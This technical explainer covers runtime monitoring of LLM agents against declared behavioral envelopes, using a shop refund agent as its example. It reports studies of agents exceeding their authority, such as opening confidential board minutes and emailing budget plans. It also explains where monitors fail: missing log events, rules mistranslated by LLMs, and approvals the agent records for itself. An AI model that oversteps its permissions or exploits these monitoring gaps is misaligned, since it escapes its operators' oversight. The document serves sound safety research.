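# Runtime verification of LLM agents against declared behavioral envelopes

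## LLM agents, execution traces and runtime monitors

Runtime verification checks a program while it runs. A separate program, the monitor, compares a record of what the running program has done so far with rules written beforehand. The method was developed for ordinary software, and during 2025 and 2026 researchers applied it to agents built from large language models (LLMs), which now handle email, payments and documents for people.

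To monitor an agent, an operator first writes its behavioral envelope, which declares the actions, orderings, limits and patterns to expect from it. The monitor then compares each run with the envelope. The operator can also choose to automatically reduce what the agent may do without human approval when a run matches the envelope poorly. This is called de-escalation, and it only makes sense if the comparison is reliable.

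### Agents, tool calls and traces

An LLM on its own produces text. An agent is an LLM with tools, which are functions in other software that it can call, and a loop that connects the two. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes the standard loop. The model receives its standing instructions and a task, and replies with a structured request to use a tool. Software outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then requests another tool or writes its final answer.

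Each such request is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to run it with. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a language for writing procedural rules about agents, records each step of a run as a tool name, its arguments, the result and the position in the run. The trace is the time-ordered record of these steps and the messages.

The monitor has access only to the execution trace. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) state in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that their monitors neither observe nor constrain the model's internal reasoning. This is less of a handicap than it sounds, because the reasoning affects the outside world only through the calls it leads to, as Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*.

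Take a customer-service agent for an online shop. It has five tools: it can find a customer, read an order, ask the customer for confirmation, issue a refund and send an email. A customer writes that the kettle in order 7731 arrived broken, and the agent produces this trace:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | find customer (email address) | customer 208 |
| 2 | read order (7731) | kettle, 40 euros, delivered |
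| 3 | ask confirmation (order 7731, 40 euros) | yes |
| 4 | issue refund (order 7731, 40 euros) | paid |
| 5 | send email (customer 208, receipt) | sent |

Without step 3, every remaining call is one the agent makes dozens of times a day, and a filter that inspects calls one at a time would pass all four. The fault is in the order of events, so only a program that remembers the earlier steps can detect it.

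### Why watch the agent while it runs

An agent can act differently each time it runs the same task. Yagubyan ran six models on 19 office tasks, ten times each, producing 1,140 traces. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the tool sequences in two runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.87. The arguments passed to the tools were less similar, at 0.69.

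Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and they ran at the default randomness setting. Lowering it does not remove the variation, because the provider's servers batch and route requests differently each time. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports three runs of a database benchmark under identical settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of tasks, and two other models did so on 78 to 79%.

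Much of this variation is harmless. In Yagubyan's data, 90% of runs were correct where the tool sequences were most alike, and 61% where they were less alike. Agreement between arguments did not predict whether a run was correct. But his tasks were things like looking up contacts and booking meetings, where the arguments often differ only in how the model phrases a search. I would not expect the same result for refunds, where a difference in one argument can mean paying out 400 euros instead of 40.

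The classical alternative to runtime monitoring is to prove in advance that the agent will behave correctly, but nobody knows how to do this at the scale of LLM agents. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) calls it impractical because LLMs are random, opaque and continually updated. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) adds that verifying even a plain neural network is NP-hard, so in practice the computation required can grow very rapidly with the network's size. A proof may also stop holding once the agent meets conditions the proof did not assume.

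*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that exceed their authority without being attacked. It describes an agent's authority by the data it may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the request and the period over which it may act. Drift is any action outside those bounds that comes from the agent's own pursuit of the user's goal.

Their benchmark has 648 tasks in seven domains. Each task has a set of permitted steps that is enough to complete it and several shortcuts, and the tool results contain information that tempts the agent to take them. In one example, the agent has to summarize a quarterly financial report for the marketing team and finds a mention of an upcoming board meeting. In a compliant run, the agent reads the report, emails the summary and stops. In a drifting run, it also opens the confidential board minutes and includes the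 budget plans in the email. The agent delivers the summary in both runs. The benchmark uses a fixed list of forbidden calls for each task to determine whether a run drifted, and another LLM to judge whether it succeeded.

Cao and colleagues collected 25,207 runs from 13 models. The six models that completed more than 90% of their runs drifted in 43 to 61% of runs. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in 92% of runs and drifted in 57%, and only 40% of its runs succeeded without drifting. Llama-4-Maverick drifted in just 3% of runs, but it completed only 27%, so it had fewer chances to overstep.

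Most tasks could be completed without drift, since at least one run did so for 86.18% of them. Of the remaining 89 tasks, no model completed 54, and only runs that drifted completed the other 35. Each model's drift rate barely changed over four repetitions, so chance in the sampling does not explain the drift either. Adding a planner that hands steps to an executor cut one model's drift rate from 61% to 8%, but its success rate among runs without drift fell from 94% to 23%.

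These rates are weak evidence of how often deployed agents drift, because the benchmark is a stress test. Its automatic filter accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted, and people reviewed the tasks that kept failing. A human audit of 20 tasks found the compliant path sound in 14. Drift is also less clearly linked to capability than the correlation of 0.86 between success and drift across the 13 models suggests. At the level of individual runs, the association almost vanishes once the analysis accounts for model family and domain.

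The study does show that competent agents can overstep repeatedly when an unauthorized shortcut is available, even where a permitted but more laborious route would work. Many of the bounds were unstated professional norms, and a monitor cannot check a norm that nobody has written down. The refund agent, for example, has permission to read orders, so reading ten of the customer's old orders before refunding a kettle would be a violation only if the envelope set an explicit limit.

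### What runtime verification checks

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define runtime verification by comparing it with model checking and testing. Model checking examines every possible execution of a system. It needs a complete model of the system, and the number of possible states often becomes unmanageable. Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Runtime verification takes one execution and checks whether a given rule permits it.

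Checking a single run is far easier than verifying every possible run, and it needs no model of the system's internals, so it suits LLM agents. The monitor can work online, during the run, or offline, on a recording. It proves nothing about paths the agent did not take, so even ten thousand refund runs without a violation don't prove that the next one will comply.

Bauer and colleagues also limit runtime verification to detection. Stopping a refund requires an enforcement point, a place in the software that can hold the call until the monitor returns a verdict.

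### Rules about order and time

Temporal logic extends ordinary true-or-false statements with operators that refer to other moments in a sequence. Three of them cover most of what the refund agent needs:

| Operator | Meaning | Refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| always | the statement holds now and at every later step | always (refund → amount at most 200 euros) |
| eventually within k steps | the statement holds now or at one of the next k steps | always (refund → eventually within 3 steps, email) |
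| once in the past | the statement holds now or held at some earlier step | always (refund of order o → once in the past, confirmation for order o) |

The letter o in the last rule matters. Without it, a customer's confirmation for order 7731 would also license a refund of order 7732.

"Step" also needs a definition. Xiao and colleagues count each agent action and the tool's result together as one step. Ferrando (2026) warns in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that filtering events before they reach the monitor changes what such a bound means. If the filter drops all the order readings, "within 3 steps" allows the agent more actions than the person who wrote the rule intended.

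Kekatos and colleagues tested "once in the past" rules on recorded runs. In one recording, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, gets confirmation for a deletion, and then carries it out. The monitor raises no alarm because the approval came before the deletion. In another, the agent exports data without approval anywhere in the recording, and the monitor raises an alarm.

On AgentDojo, a collection of agent runs with and without attacks, five such rules caught 70.1% of the successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs (36 of 123). The false alarms came from missing data rather than faulty logic. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approval events, so the rule "a risky action needs an earlier approval" treated every risky action as a violation.

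### A monitor reading the trace

A monitor for the confirmation rule needs only three states for each order. It treats an order as confirmed only when the customer answers yes, because the agent's request for confirmation doesn't show that the customer agreed. Bauer and colleagues build the same state machine for a C++ program that must not start a thread before it has finished initializing.

| Current state | Event | Next state |
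|---|---|---|
| waiting (undecided) | confirmation | confirmed |
| waiting (undecided) | refund | violated |
| waiting (undecided) | anything else | waiting |
| confirmed (true) | anything | confirmed |
| violated (false) | anything | violated |

On the kettle trace, the machine stays in "waiting" through steps 1 and 2, then moves to "confirmed" at step 3 and remains there. On the trace without step 3, the refund arrives while the machine is still in "waiting", so the machine immediately moves to "violated" and remains there even if a confirmation is obtained later.

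"Confirmed" is just as permanent, so if the agent refunds the same kettle twice, this monitor still returns true. The rule only requires that some confirmation came first. A limit of one refund per order needs a separate rule.

### What an unfinished trace can settle

During a run, the monitor has access only to a prefix, the part of the trace that exists so far. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts: true if every possible continuation of the prefix satisfies the rule, false if no continuation does, and undecided otherwise. True and false are final, so software can rely on a verdict of false when it acts, provided that the trace is accurate and the rule is right.

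The verdicts a monitor can reach depend on the kind of rule it checks. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard account of safety and liveness properties. A safety property forbids something bad, and any execution that violates it has an identifiable point after which no continuation can repair the violation. If a rule forbids refunds without confirmation, that point is when an unconfirmed refund is issued. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, and every partial execution can still be extended into one that satisfies it. "Every refund eventually leads to an email" is a liveness property because the email could still come, however long the customer has waited.

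Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L be the set of all executions except those in S but outside P. The executions common to S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If some prefix had none, all its continuations would be in S but outside P, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which is impossible because S is the smallest.

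An operator can make violations of the email rule detectable by adding a deadline. If the agent could run forever, no prefix would settle "every refund eventually leads to an email", because the missing email might still arrive and a later refund might still go without one. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly when no continuation of it can produce a verdict of true or false, and they call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. Adding "within 3 steps" turns the email rule into a safety property, so the monitor can return false as soon as the third step passes without an email.

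Monitors can decide some properties that are not safety properties. For example, "The agent eventually sends an email" is a liveness property, but a monitor can declare it true once the agent sends its first email. Bauer and colleagues also give examples of monitorable properties that are neither safety nor liveness properties.

Real agent runs end, so the operator can also settle an open obligation at the end of the run. In Xiao and colleagues' system, a rule stays pending until the required response arrives, and fails if the session closes without it. Elkoussy and Perez also evaluate such rules after the run. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a stricter system that blocks the agent's closing call until the task is complete.

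Finding no violations so far does not mean that an agent has satisfied a rule. For example, the verdict on "no refund exceeds 200 euros" stays undecided throughout a compliant run, because the next call could refund 500 euros. Ferrando makes the same point about monitors that only look for violations.

### From verdicts to scores

A yes-or-no verdict is enough when an agent attempts a refund without confirmation, because the enforcement point can hold the call before any money moves. But an agent's behaviour can also drift gradually without a single forbidden call. It may read a few more orders each week than its work requires, or issue refunds in 9% of conversations where it used to issue them in 5%. Acting on this drift requires a divergence score, which measures how far the behaviour is from the envelope, and a threshold at which the agent's authority is reduced.

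Elkoussy and Perez score a run by adding up the weights of the rules it violated, dividing by the total weight of all the rules and subtracting the result from 1. People choose the weights, and Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that this choice strongly affects the score. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes signal temporal logic, which measures by how much a rule holds, and observes that safety is probabilistic for agents with random behaviour.

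It is still an open question whether a divergence score can be reliable enough for software to reduce an agent's authority without a human decision. A score that triggered as often on harmless runs as the AgentDojo rules did would take authority away from a well-behaved refund agent in nearly three runs out of ten, while one that triggered too rarely would let improper refunds through.

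## Declaring what the agent may do

A behavioral envelope consists of clauses that a program can check against a trace. Checking some clauses requires only the arguments of one call. Checking others requires the history of the conversation or of the customer's account, and a few depend on what a piece of text means. The kind of clause determines how much the monitor has to store and how far an operator can trust its verdict.

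### The refund agent's envelope

In the table, refund(o, a) stands for an attempt to pay back *a* euros for order *o*. The monitor checks the conditions on a refund when the agent attempts it, before any money moves. The limits are examples.

| Kind of clause | In words | As a formula | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a single call | A refund is at most 200 euros | always (refund(o, a) → a ≤ 200) | hard |
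| Earlier event required | The customer has agreed to this refund and this amount | always (refund(o, a) → once in the past, agreed(o, a)) | hard |
| Earlier event excluded | The agent never refunds an order twice | always (refund(o, a) → no earlier refund of o) | hard |
| Time window | An email follows each refund within 3 steps | always (refund(o, a) → eventually within 3 steps, email) | soft |
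| Rate | The agent reads at most 5 orders in any 10 minutes of a conversation | always (readings in the last 10 minutes ≤ 5) | hard |
| Budget | A customer receives at most 300 euros in any 30 days | always (refund to customer c → sum of c's refunds over 30 days, this one included, ≤ 300) | hard |
| Judgment about text | The customer's messages report a damaged or missing item | always (refund(o, a) → J(messages) ≥ 0.9), where J is a classifier's score | hard |
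| Reference distribution | The mix of tool calls stays close to that of accepted runs | distance(recent mix, reference mix) ≤ θ | scored |

The limit on a single call is the easiest to check because the monitor needs no memory of earlier calls, but a call within the limit isn't necessarily allowed. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) point out in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* that a refund within the authorized limit may still need the customer's consent or a manager's review, or may fall in a blackout period.

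The agreement clause specifies the amount as well as the order, since otherwise a customer's agreement to a refund of 40 euros would also cover one of 400. Gaps in the log have opposite effects on this clause and the ban on double refunds. A missing record of the customer's agreement makes the monitor block a legitimate refund, which is how the false alarms of Kekatos and colleagues arose, while a missing record of the first refund makes it allow a second. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) expresses its rules in Datalog, a database query language. Both errors follow from Datalog's convention of treating any fact that is neither recorded nor derivable from the rules as false.

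Their rules can also check whether earlier data may have influenced a call. They mark an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and they track sensitive data in the same way. One rule blocks any message to an outsider that depends on both untrusted and sensitive data. In customer service, every refund depends on a customer's message, which is untrusted, so a rule that blocked any refund that depends on untrusted input would block them all.

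A rate limits the number of calls, and a budget limits the total of the amounts in them. Without either, the agent can repeat a permitted call indefinitely. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this gap in the instructions that NVIDIA ships for agents. One workflow had no limit on retries, and the agent kept resubmitting GPU jobs after failed evaluations. NVIDIA acknowledged that the cost was a real concern. The refund budget covers 30 days, far longer than one conversation, so the monitor needs a running total from outside the trace.

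The clause about damage requires interpreting the customer's words. Datalog can call outside functions, and Palumbo and colleagues allow these to include classifiers. The rule always gives the same verdict for the same score, but the score can be wrong. If the clause is hard, the agent may never act against the classifier, even when the classifier is wrong.

No single call can violate the reference distribution. Suppose 1,000 accepted conversations contain 1,000 customer lookups (33.3% of calls), 1,200 order readings (40.0%), 60 requests for confirmation (2.0%), 50 refunds (1.7%) and 690 emails (23.0%). These percentages are the reference distribution. If the agent starts issuing refunds in 9% of conversations instead of 5%, with a request for confirmation each time, refunds rise only from 1.7% to about 2.9% of all calls. An operator who worries about refunds should therefore also declare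 how many to expect per conversation.

### Listing what is forbidden or what is permitted

Palumbo and colleagues distinguish blocking policies, which allow an action unless a rule forbids it, from positive authorization policies, which refuse an action unless a rule permits it. Their monitor supports both. It refuses an action if any rule denies it, even if another rule allows it. It permits an action if at least one rule allows it and none denies it, and it uses the operator's default if no rule applies.

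The default matters most when the agent encounters something new. Suppose the shop adds a sixth tool that issues store credit. The money clauses in the envelope above cover only refunds, so under a default of "allow" the agent could issue 500 euros in credit without approval and break no rule. Under a default of "deny", the enforcement point would hold the first attempt, and customers would wait until somebody extended the list. A list of permitted actions therefore catches violations that a list of forbidden patterns would miss, but it also causes false alarms and lost work.

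Li and colleagues measured the second drawback by comparing their monitor with Progent, an earlier system that turns a policy into a list of permitted tool calls. Progent flagged 47 of 80 acceptable runs, each time because its list lacked a harmless call. It also missed 32 of the 72 runs with a violation, because a list of permitted calls does little to restrict their order.

This comparison probably overstates the drawback for a refund agent. The agents in the test could run shell commands and scripts, and no policy lists every safe command and file path. Li and colleagues also adapted the rules for Progent themselves, to use it as a baseline for their own system. An agent with five tools and a few arguments is much easier to describe completely. A sensible envelope for it permits those tools by name, denies all others by default, and uses forbidden patterns to restrict amounts and the order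 of calls.

Several parties may help decide what goes on the list. In the framework of Kaul and colleagues, the access system, the agent's owner and the site that carries out the action each return permit, review or deny, and the most restrictive answer applies. If the shop permits a refund of 150 euros but the payment provider requires a review above 100, the refund goes to review. A reviewer's approval can satisfy the review requirement but cannot override a denial.

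### Contracts with room for recovery

Some violations do little harm if the agent corrects them quickly. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, builds this into the declaration. He borrows the idea of a contract from software engineering, where a component states what it requires and what it guarantees. His contract is a tuple with six parts, C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R):

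| Part | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| P, preconditions | must hold in the initial state | the customer has logged in |
| I_hard, hard invariants | must hold in every state | every refunded order has the customer's agreement |
| I_soft, soft invariants | may fail briefly | no refund is waiting for its email |
| G_hard, hard governance rules | must hold for every action | a refund is at most 200 euros |
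| G_soft, soft governance rules | may fail briefly | a reply has at most 150 words |
| R, recovery | maps a broken soft rule and the current state to corrective actions | send the missing email |

The recovery part need not cover every case. If it provides no correction, the monitor reports a failed recovery and leaves the decision to a human operator or the software that coordinates the agent.

Because invariants apply to states rather than actions, the invariant about agreement, taken literally, becomes false only after an improper refund has been paid. To prevent the payment, the enforcement point has to work out what state the call would produce and check the invariant against that state.

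Because LLMs are random, Bhardwaj does not demand perfect compliance. He defines (p, δ, k)-satisfaction over a run of T steps. Let H(t) be the share of hard rules that hold at step t, and S(t) the share of soft rules. Given that the preconditions hold at the start, the agent satisfies the contract if both of these are true:

- **Hard guarantee:** P[H(t) = 1 at every step t from 0 to T] ≥ p.
- **Soft guarantee:** P[whenever S(t) < 1 − δ, there is a step t′ from t to min(t + k, T) with S(t′) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ p.

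Here p is the required probability, δ is the tolerated share of broken soft rules, and k is the number of steps within which the agent must recover. Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 where safety is critical and says 0.90 may be enough for an agent that only advises.

These statements describe the agent's behavior over many runs, so no single trace can confirm them. If the runs are independent, an operator needs 299 of them without a hard violation to be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. Even then, up to one run in a hundred may break a hard rule. An enforcement point can do better than the agent because it can stop a bad attempt before it takes effect.

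The soft guarantee allows repeated violations. With ten soft rules and δ = 0.1, the agent can break the same rule at every step of every run, because 90% of the rules still hold. With two soft rules, the same δ allows no violations. An agent can also break a soft rule at every second step and still satisfy the guarantee with k = 1, as long as it ends the run in compliance. To prevent repeated violations, an operator has to add a limit on their total number.

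Bhardwaj classifies the hard rules as safety properties and recovery within k steps as "bounded liveness". But recovery within a fixed k is also a safety property, like the email rule with its deadline, because if the agent breaks a soft rule at step t and has not returned to compliance by step t + k, nothing that happens later can repair the failure.

### What recovery buys

Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with a small calculation. Take an agent that complies at each step with probability q = 0.99, and a run of T = 100 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of a run without any violation is

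q^T = 0.99^100 ≈ 36.6%.

Now add a recovery mechanism that repairs a violation in time with probability r = 0.95. A given step leaves an unrepaired violation with probability (1 − q)(1 − r) = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The chance that this happens at one or more of the 100 steps is at most the sum of the 100 probabilities, which is 5%. So

P(every violation repaired) ≥ 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r) = 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%.

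The two percentages measure different things. Recovery doesn't change the chance of a violation, and 63.4% of runs still contain at least one. This hardly matters if the violation is a late email. But if it is a refund to the wrong person, the relevant figure is still the 36.6% of runs without a violation, unless the shop can get the money back.

Under Bhardwaj's assumptions, the probability still decays exponentially, only about twenty times more slowly, although he describes the result as turning exponential decay into linear decay. The exact probability after 100 steps is 0.9995^100, or about 95.1%. The straight line is a lower bound that reaches zero at 2,000 steps, where the exact probability is about 37%.

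The 36.6% figure depends heavily on the assumption that steps are independent. Suppose that 2% of runs break a rule at half their steps and the rest break none. The average violation rate is still 1% per step, but 98% of runs now comply throughout. If instead every run contained exactly one violation, no run would comply throughout. Depending on how violations cluster, an average of 1% per step is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 99% of runs complying throughout. Agents' mistakes probably do cluster, because a misreading early in a conversation stays in the model's input and affects later steps.

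The 95% bound holds even when violations cluster this way. Runs average one violation each, and 5% of violations go unrepaired, so there are 0.05 unrepaired violations per run on average. At most 5% of runs can then contain one, however the violations are spread. The bound equals the recovery rate r in this example because the average is exactly one violation per run. It does require a recovery rate that holds in deployment. If the same LLM that misread the conversation also carries out the repair, a rate measured on easy test violations will be too high. Bhardwaj's experiments found recovery rates from 17% to 100% depending on the model, and a rate of 17% would guarantee only that 17% of runs have no unrepaired violations.

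### Delegation envelopes

A contract describes how a whole run should go. An operator also needs to know which actions the agent may take without asking. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call this set a delegation envelope. Their paper is a conceptual framework without experiments, but its definitions are precise enough to use. The deterministic version is

D = {a : σ(a) and ε(a) and π(a) and ι(a)}.

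An action *a* belongs to the envelope if it fits the task (σ), rests on admissible evidence (ε), follows the permitted procedure (π) and lies within the agent's authority (ι). For a refund, this means the agent has the order the customer means, takes the price from the order record, has the customer's agreement, and refunds less than 200 euros. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates or does nothing outside it.

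One example is an agent that rebooks business trips. It may act alone on domestic flights in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than a cap the company declares, such as 200 dollars, and it may only use airline prices less than 15 minutes old. Within those limits, it can place a hold on a fare and draft a notification. It asks about an increase close to the cap, and it may not change an international itinerary without approval. The formula only determines whether an action is inside or outside the limits, so an operator who wants the agent to ask near the cap has to declare how near, for example between 180 and 200 dollars.

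Often the conditions themselves are uncertain, as with the classifier that decides whether a customer has reported damage. The risk-sensitive envelope therefore admits an action only if

Pr[σ(a) and ε(a) and π(a) and ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a)),

where R(a) is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. The refund agent could require a probability of 0.80 for refunds up to 20 euros, 0.90 up to 100 euros and 0.98 up to 200 euros. At a probability of 0.93, it would refund a 40-euro kettle by itself and pass a 150-euro coffee machine to a person. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 93% of the refunds scored at 0.93 really do meet the conditions.

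A combination of steps can be forbidden even when each step is permitted on its own. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a user who may draft payment instructions and may approve payments, but may not do both in the same workflow. They therefore add a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover ordering, separation of duties and accumulated risk. The refund budget is one such condition.

They also prove that if every revised condition is at least as strict as the old one, the new envelope lies inside the old one. This matters for de-escalation because the change cannot give the agent new permissions. The guarantee does not apply if the revision adds a tool or splits one action into several.

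### One refund rule in two languages

Languages for such rules differ mainly in where they keep the agent's history. Take the clause that the customer must have agreed before the agent issues a refund. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, write a rule as a trigger, a check and an enforcement:

```
rule @confirm_refund
trigger issue_refund
check !customer_agreed
enforce user_inspection
end
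```

When the agent is about to issue a refund, the monitor checks whether the customer has agreed. If not, it prompts the user to approve or stop the action. The other enforcement options are to stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have an LLM examine the situation. The rule is easy to read, but it relies on the predicate `customer_agreed` to keep track of what happened earlier. A programmer has to write that predicate separately, and it must look up the right order and amount.

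Wang and colleagues use a similar rule for an assistant that transfers money for its owner, where the user is the right person to ask. In the shop, the user is the customer, who has good reason to say yes. User inspection can get the customer's agreement, but a manager's approval needs a different enforcement action.

Agent-C, the system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, puts the history into the rule:

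```
before(
  issue_refund(order_id=o1), True,
  action_confirmed(action_name=n, action_id=o2),
  n == "issue_refund" && o2 == o1
)
```

The first line inside the brackets gives the restricted call and the condition under which the rule applies, which here is always met. The next line gives the call that must have come earlier, and the last requires both calls to concern the same order. To tie the agreement to an amount as well, the operator would have to add an amount to both calls.

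Rules in Agent-C can also query the current state of the shop's systems. One rule compares the payment method for a refund with the one on the order, which may never have appeared in the trace. Such queries could also supply the running total for the refund budget. An "after" rule requires a later call, such as the email, but sets no deadline in steps. Li and colleagues' language can require a response within the next ℓ events, so it can express the email clause directly.

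In any of these languages, "confirmed" may not mean that the customer approved the action. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, action_confirmed is a tool that the agent calls to record the customer's approval. The rule therefore guarantees only that the agent recorded an approval before the refund, and an agent that misunderstood the customer could record one that the customer never gave. It is safer to have the customer press a button that records the approval directly in the log.

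A clause also has to state what happens when the agent breaks it, and the consequence is often mild. *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents through the operating system, derives its rules from 607 written policies. In those rules, 66% of clauses only send a notification, 29% block the action and 5% kill the process. Conditions about what has happened after or since an earlier event appear in 28% of the policies.

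### From written policy to rules

Most operators already have a policy in ordinary language. Turning it into rules requires finding the tool calls and data fields that the words refer to, and getting the logic right. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) shows both on an in-car assistant. An LLM first splits compound sentences into rules with one condition and one remedy each. It then fills in a form for each rule, listing the tool that reads the state, the field to check, a comparison, a threshold and the required action.

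One policy requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The resulting rule checks the window positions and creates an order to close each one above 20%. If the windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, it creates two orders, for the driver's and the front passenger's windows.

LLMs rarely make syntax errors when writing in a rule language. In *ActPlane*, LLM agents took 34 minutes to turn all 607 policies into rules that compiled, and only two policies needed a second attempt. But a rule that compiles can still mean the wrong thing. Across the studies that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews, more than 90% of the temporal-logic formulas that LLMs wrote were grammatically valid, but their semantic accuracy was low. Asking the policy's author about ambiguous phrases reduces these errors but does not guarantee a correct rule.

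The three systems that tested rules from LLMs report these results:

| System | Model that wrote the rules | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | OpenAI o1 | embodied agents | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
| AgentSpec | OpenAI o1 | risky code | identified 87.26% |
| AgentSpec | OpenAI o1 | autonomous driving | prevented lawbreaking in 5 of 8 scenarios |
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | customer service for a shop, no attacks | 100% of runs conformed and 42.11% also completed the task, the same as with hand-written rules |
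| VIGIL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 152 recorded runs, 72 with a violation | 89.6% precision, 95.8% recall |

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that raised an alarm. All of these figures measure the verdicts the rules produced, so they mix translation errors with other errors. In Wang and colleagues' embodied-agent test, o1's rules seldom raised a wrong alarm but missed about three in ten hazards. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones may well miss fewer.

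Li and colleagues trace missed violations to actions hidden inside scripts, which the monitor had no record of, and false alarms to mistakes in translating policies. For example, one policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the LLM dropped the word "bulk", so the monitor raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. When Li and colleagues removed the structured form that the LLM normally fills in, recall fell by 5.5 points and precision by 2.9, because the LLM more often wrote a plain ban where the policy described an ordering.

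The system also translates the policy separately for each run, using only the actions, argument names and values that occur in that run. This keeps the LLM from inventing tool names, and the software rejects any clause it cannot match to the run. An operator who wants a declaration fixed before deployment would instead have to translate the policy once against the full list of tools, then review and store the result.

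Agent-C's perfect score is less reassuring than it appears. Kamath and colleagues print two versions of the rule for reading a customer's details and call both correct. The hand-written version lets the agent read only the details of the customer it has just identified. The LLM's version lets the agent read anyone's details once it has identified somebody. Both versions scored the same, presumably because customers in a test without attacks have little reason to ask for other people's data.

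The LLM's version also adds checks for six other tools and joins them with "or". The paper defines a "before" rule as holding in any run that never calls the restricted tool. The six checks together fail only in a run that breaks all six rules, so they do almost nothing.

People also leave gaps when they write conditions by hand. In the same paper, the shop's policy lets a refund go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the hand-written condition accepts any payment identifier containing "gift_card". Unless the refund tool checks who owns the card, a refund to a stranger's gift card would go through.

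### Catching a mistranslation

Suppose the shop's policy contains the sentence "A customer may receive at most 300 euros in refunds in any 30 days", and an LLM translates it as

always (refund(o, a) → a ≤ 300).

The formula is valid and uses the right tool and number, but it limits each refund separately, while the policy limits their sum. If a customer gets refunds of 150, 100 and 80 euros for three orders in one week, the total is 330 euros and the monitor raises no alarm.

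A reviewer who reads only the formula may well miss this error, because the number 300 appears where they expect it. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure that makes such errors easier to see. Each rule keeps the identifier of its source sentence. An LLM translates the rule back into English and compares the result with that sentence, five further checks test for signs of misreading, and a person reviews the flagged rules before the policy takes effect. In this case, the back-translation would read "No single refund may exceed 300 euros", and a reviewer could easily see that the 30 days in the original are missing. The LLM that writes the back-translation should not see the original sentence, because it may repeat what the policy was supposed to say instead of translating the rule.

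A second test uses concrete runs. The reviewer writes a few short traces on either side of the limit and decides what the verdict on each should be before running the monitor. For the refund budget, the three refunds above should raise an alarm at the third, but the same refunds spread over three months should not. This test would also have exposed the flaw in the rule for customer details in Kamath and colleagues' paper, if in one of the traces the agent had identified one customer and then read the details of another.

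Comparing the mistranslated clause with the rest of the envelope can also reveal the error. Another clause already bars the agent from refunding more than 200 euros in one call, so a limit of 300 euros per call can never change a verdict. Software can search for such redundant clauses, and each one it finds is either a harmless repetition or a sign that the translation lost part of the original meaning.

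Finally, the operator can reword the sentence and translate it again. Armesto and Kolb propose measuring how stable an envelope is when the wording changes slightly. They divide the number of actions that only one of two versions permits by the number that either version permits, average this over many rewordings and subtract the result from 1. If "No customer gets back more than 300 euros over 30 days" yields a rule about sums and the original yields a rule about single refunds, only one of the two envelopes permits the 80-euro refund, and a person has to decide which rule the shop meant.

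## Recording the run so that the rules can be checked

Every clause in the refund envelope refers to events: a customer agrees, the agent requests a refund, money moves, an email goes out. A monitor can check a clause only if software records those events. Preventing a violation also requires an enforcement point, where software can hold an event before it happens, and agent software often lacks one for events it records.

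### Where to observe and where to hold

Ferrando builds AgenticRV, the monitoring system in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, around this difference. Adapters attached to the agent's software turn what happens into events with a common format. An observation event reports an activity without interrupting it. A decision event reports an operation that has not started, and the adapter holds that operation until the monitors have returned their verdicts. Each monitor receives its own view of the events. A monitor for ordering rules might get only true-or-false statements such as "the customer has confirmed", while a monitor for content gets the text of an email. A policy then combines the verdicts and determines the reaction, such as blocking the call.

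AgenticRV has adapters for LangGraph, a framework for building agents; the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools; and the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which connects agents to each other.

| Adapter | Can hold | Can only observe |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | the start of a run, explicit changes to its state, tools with a guard around them | model output, steps inside the workflow, checkpoints, errors |
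| MCP | tool calls and resource reads | results, errors, cancellations |
| A2A | outgoing messages and task requests | status updates, replies, failures |

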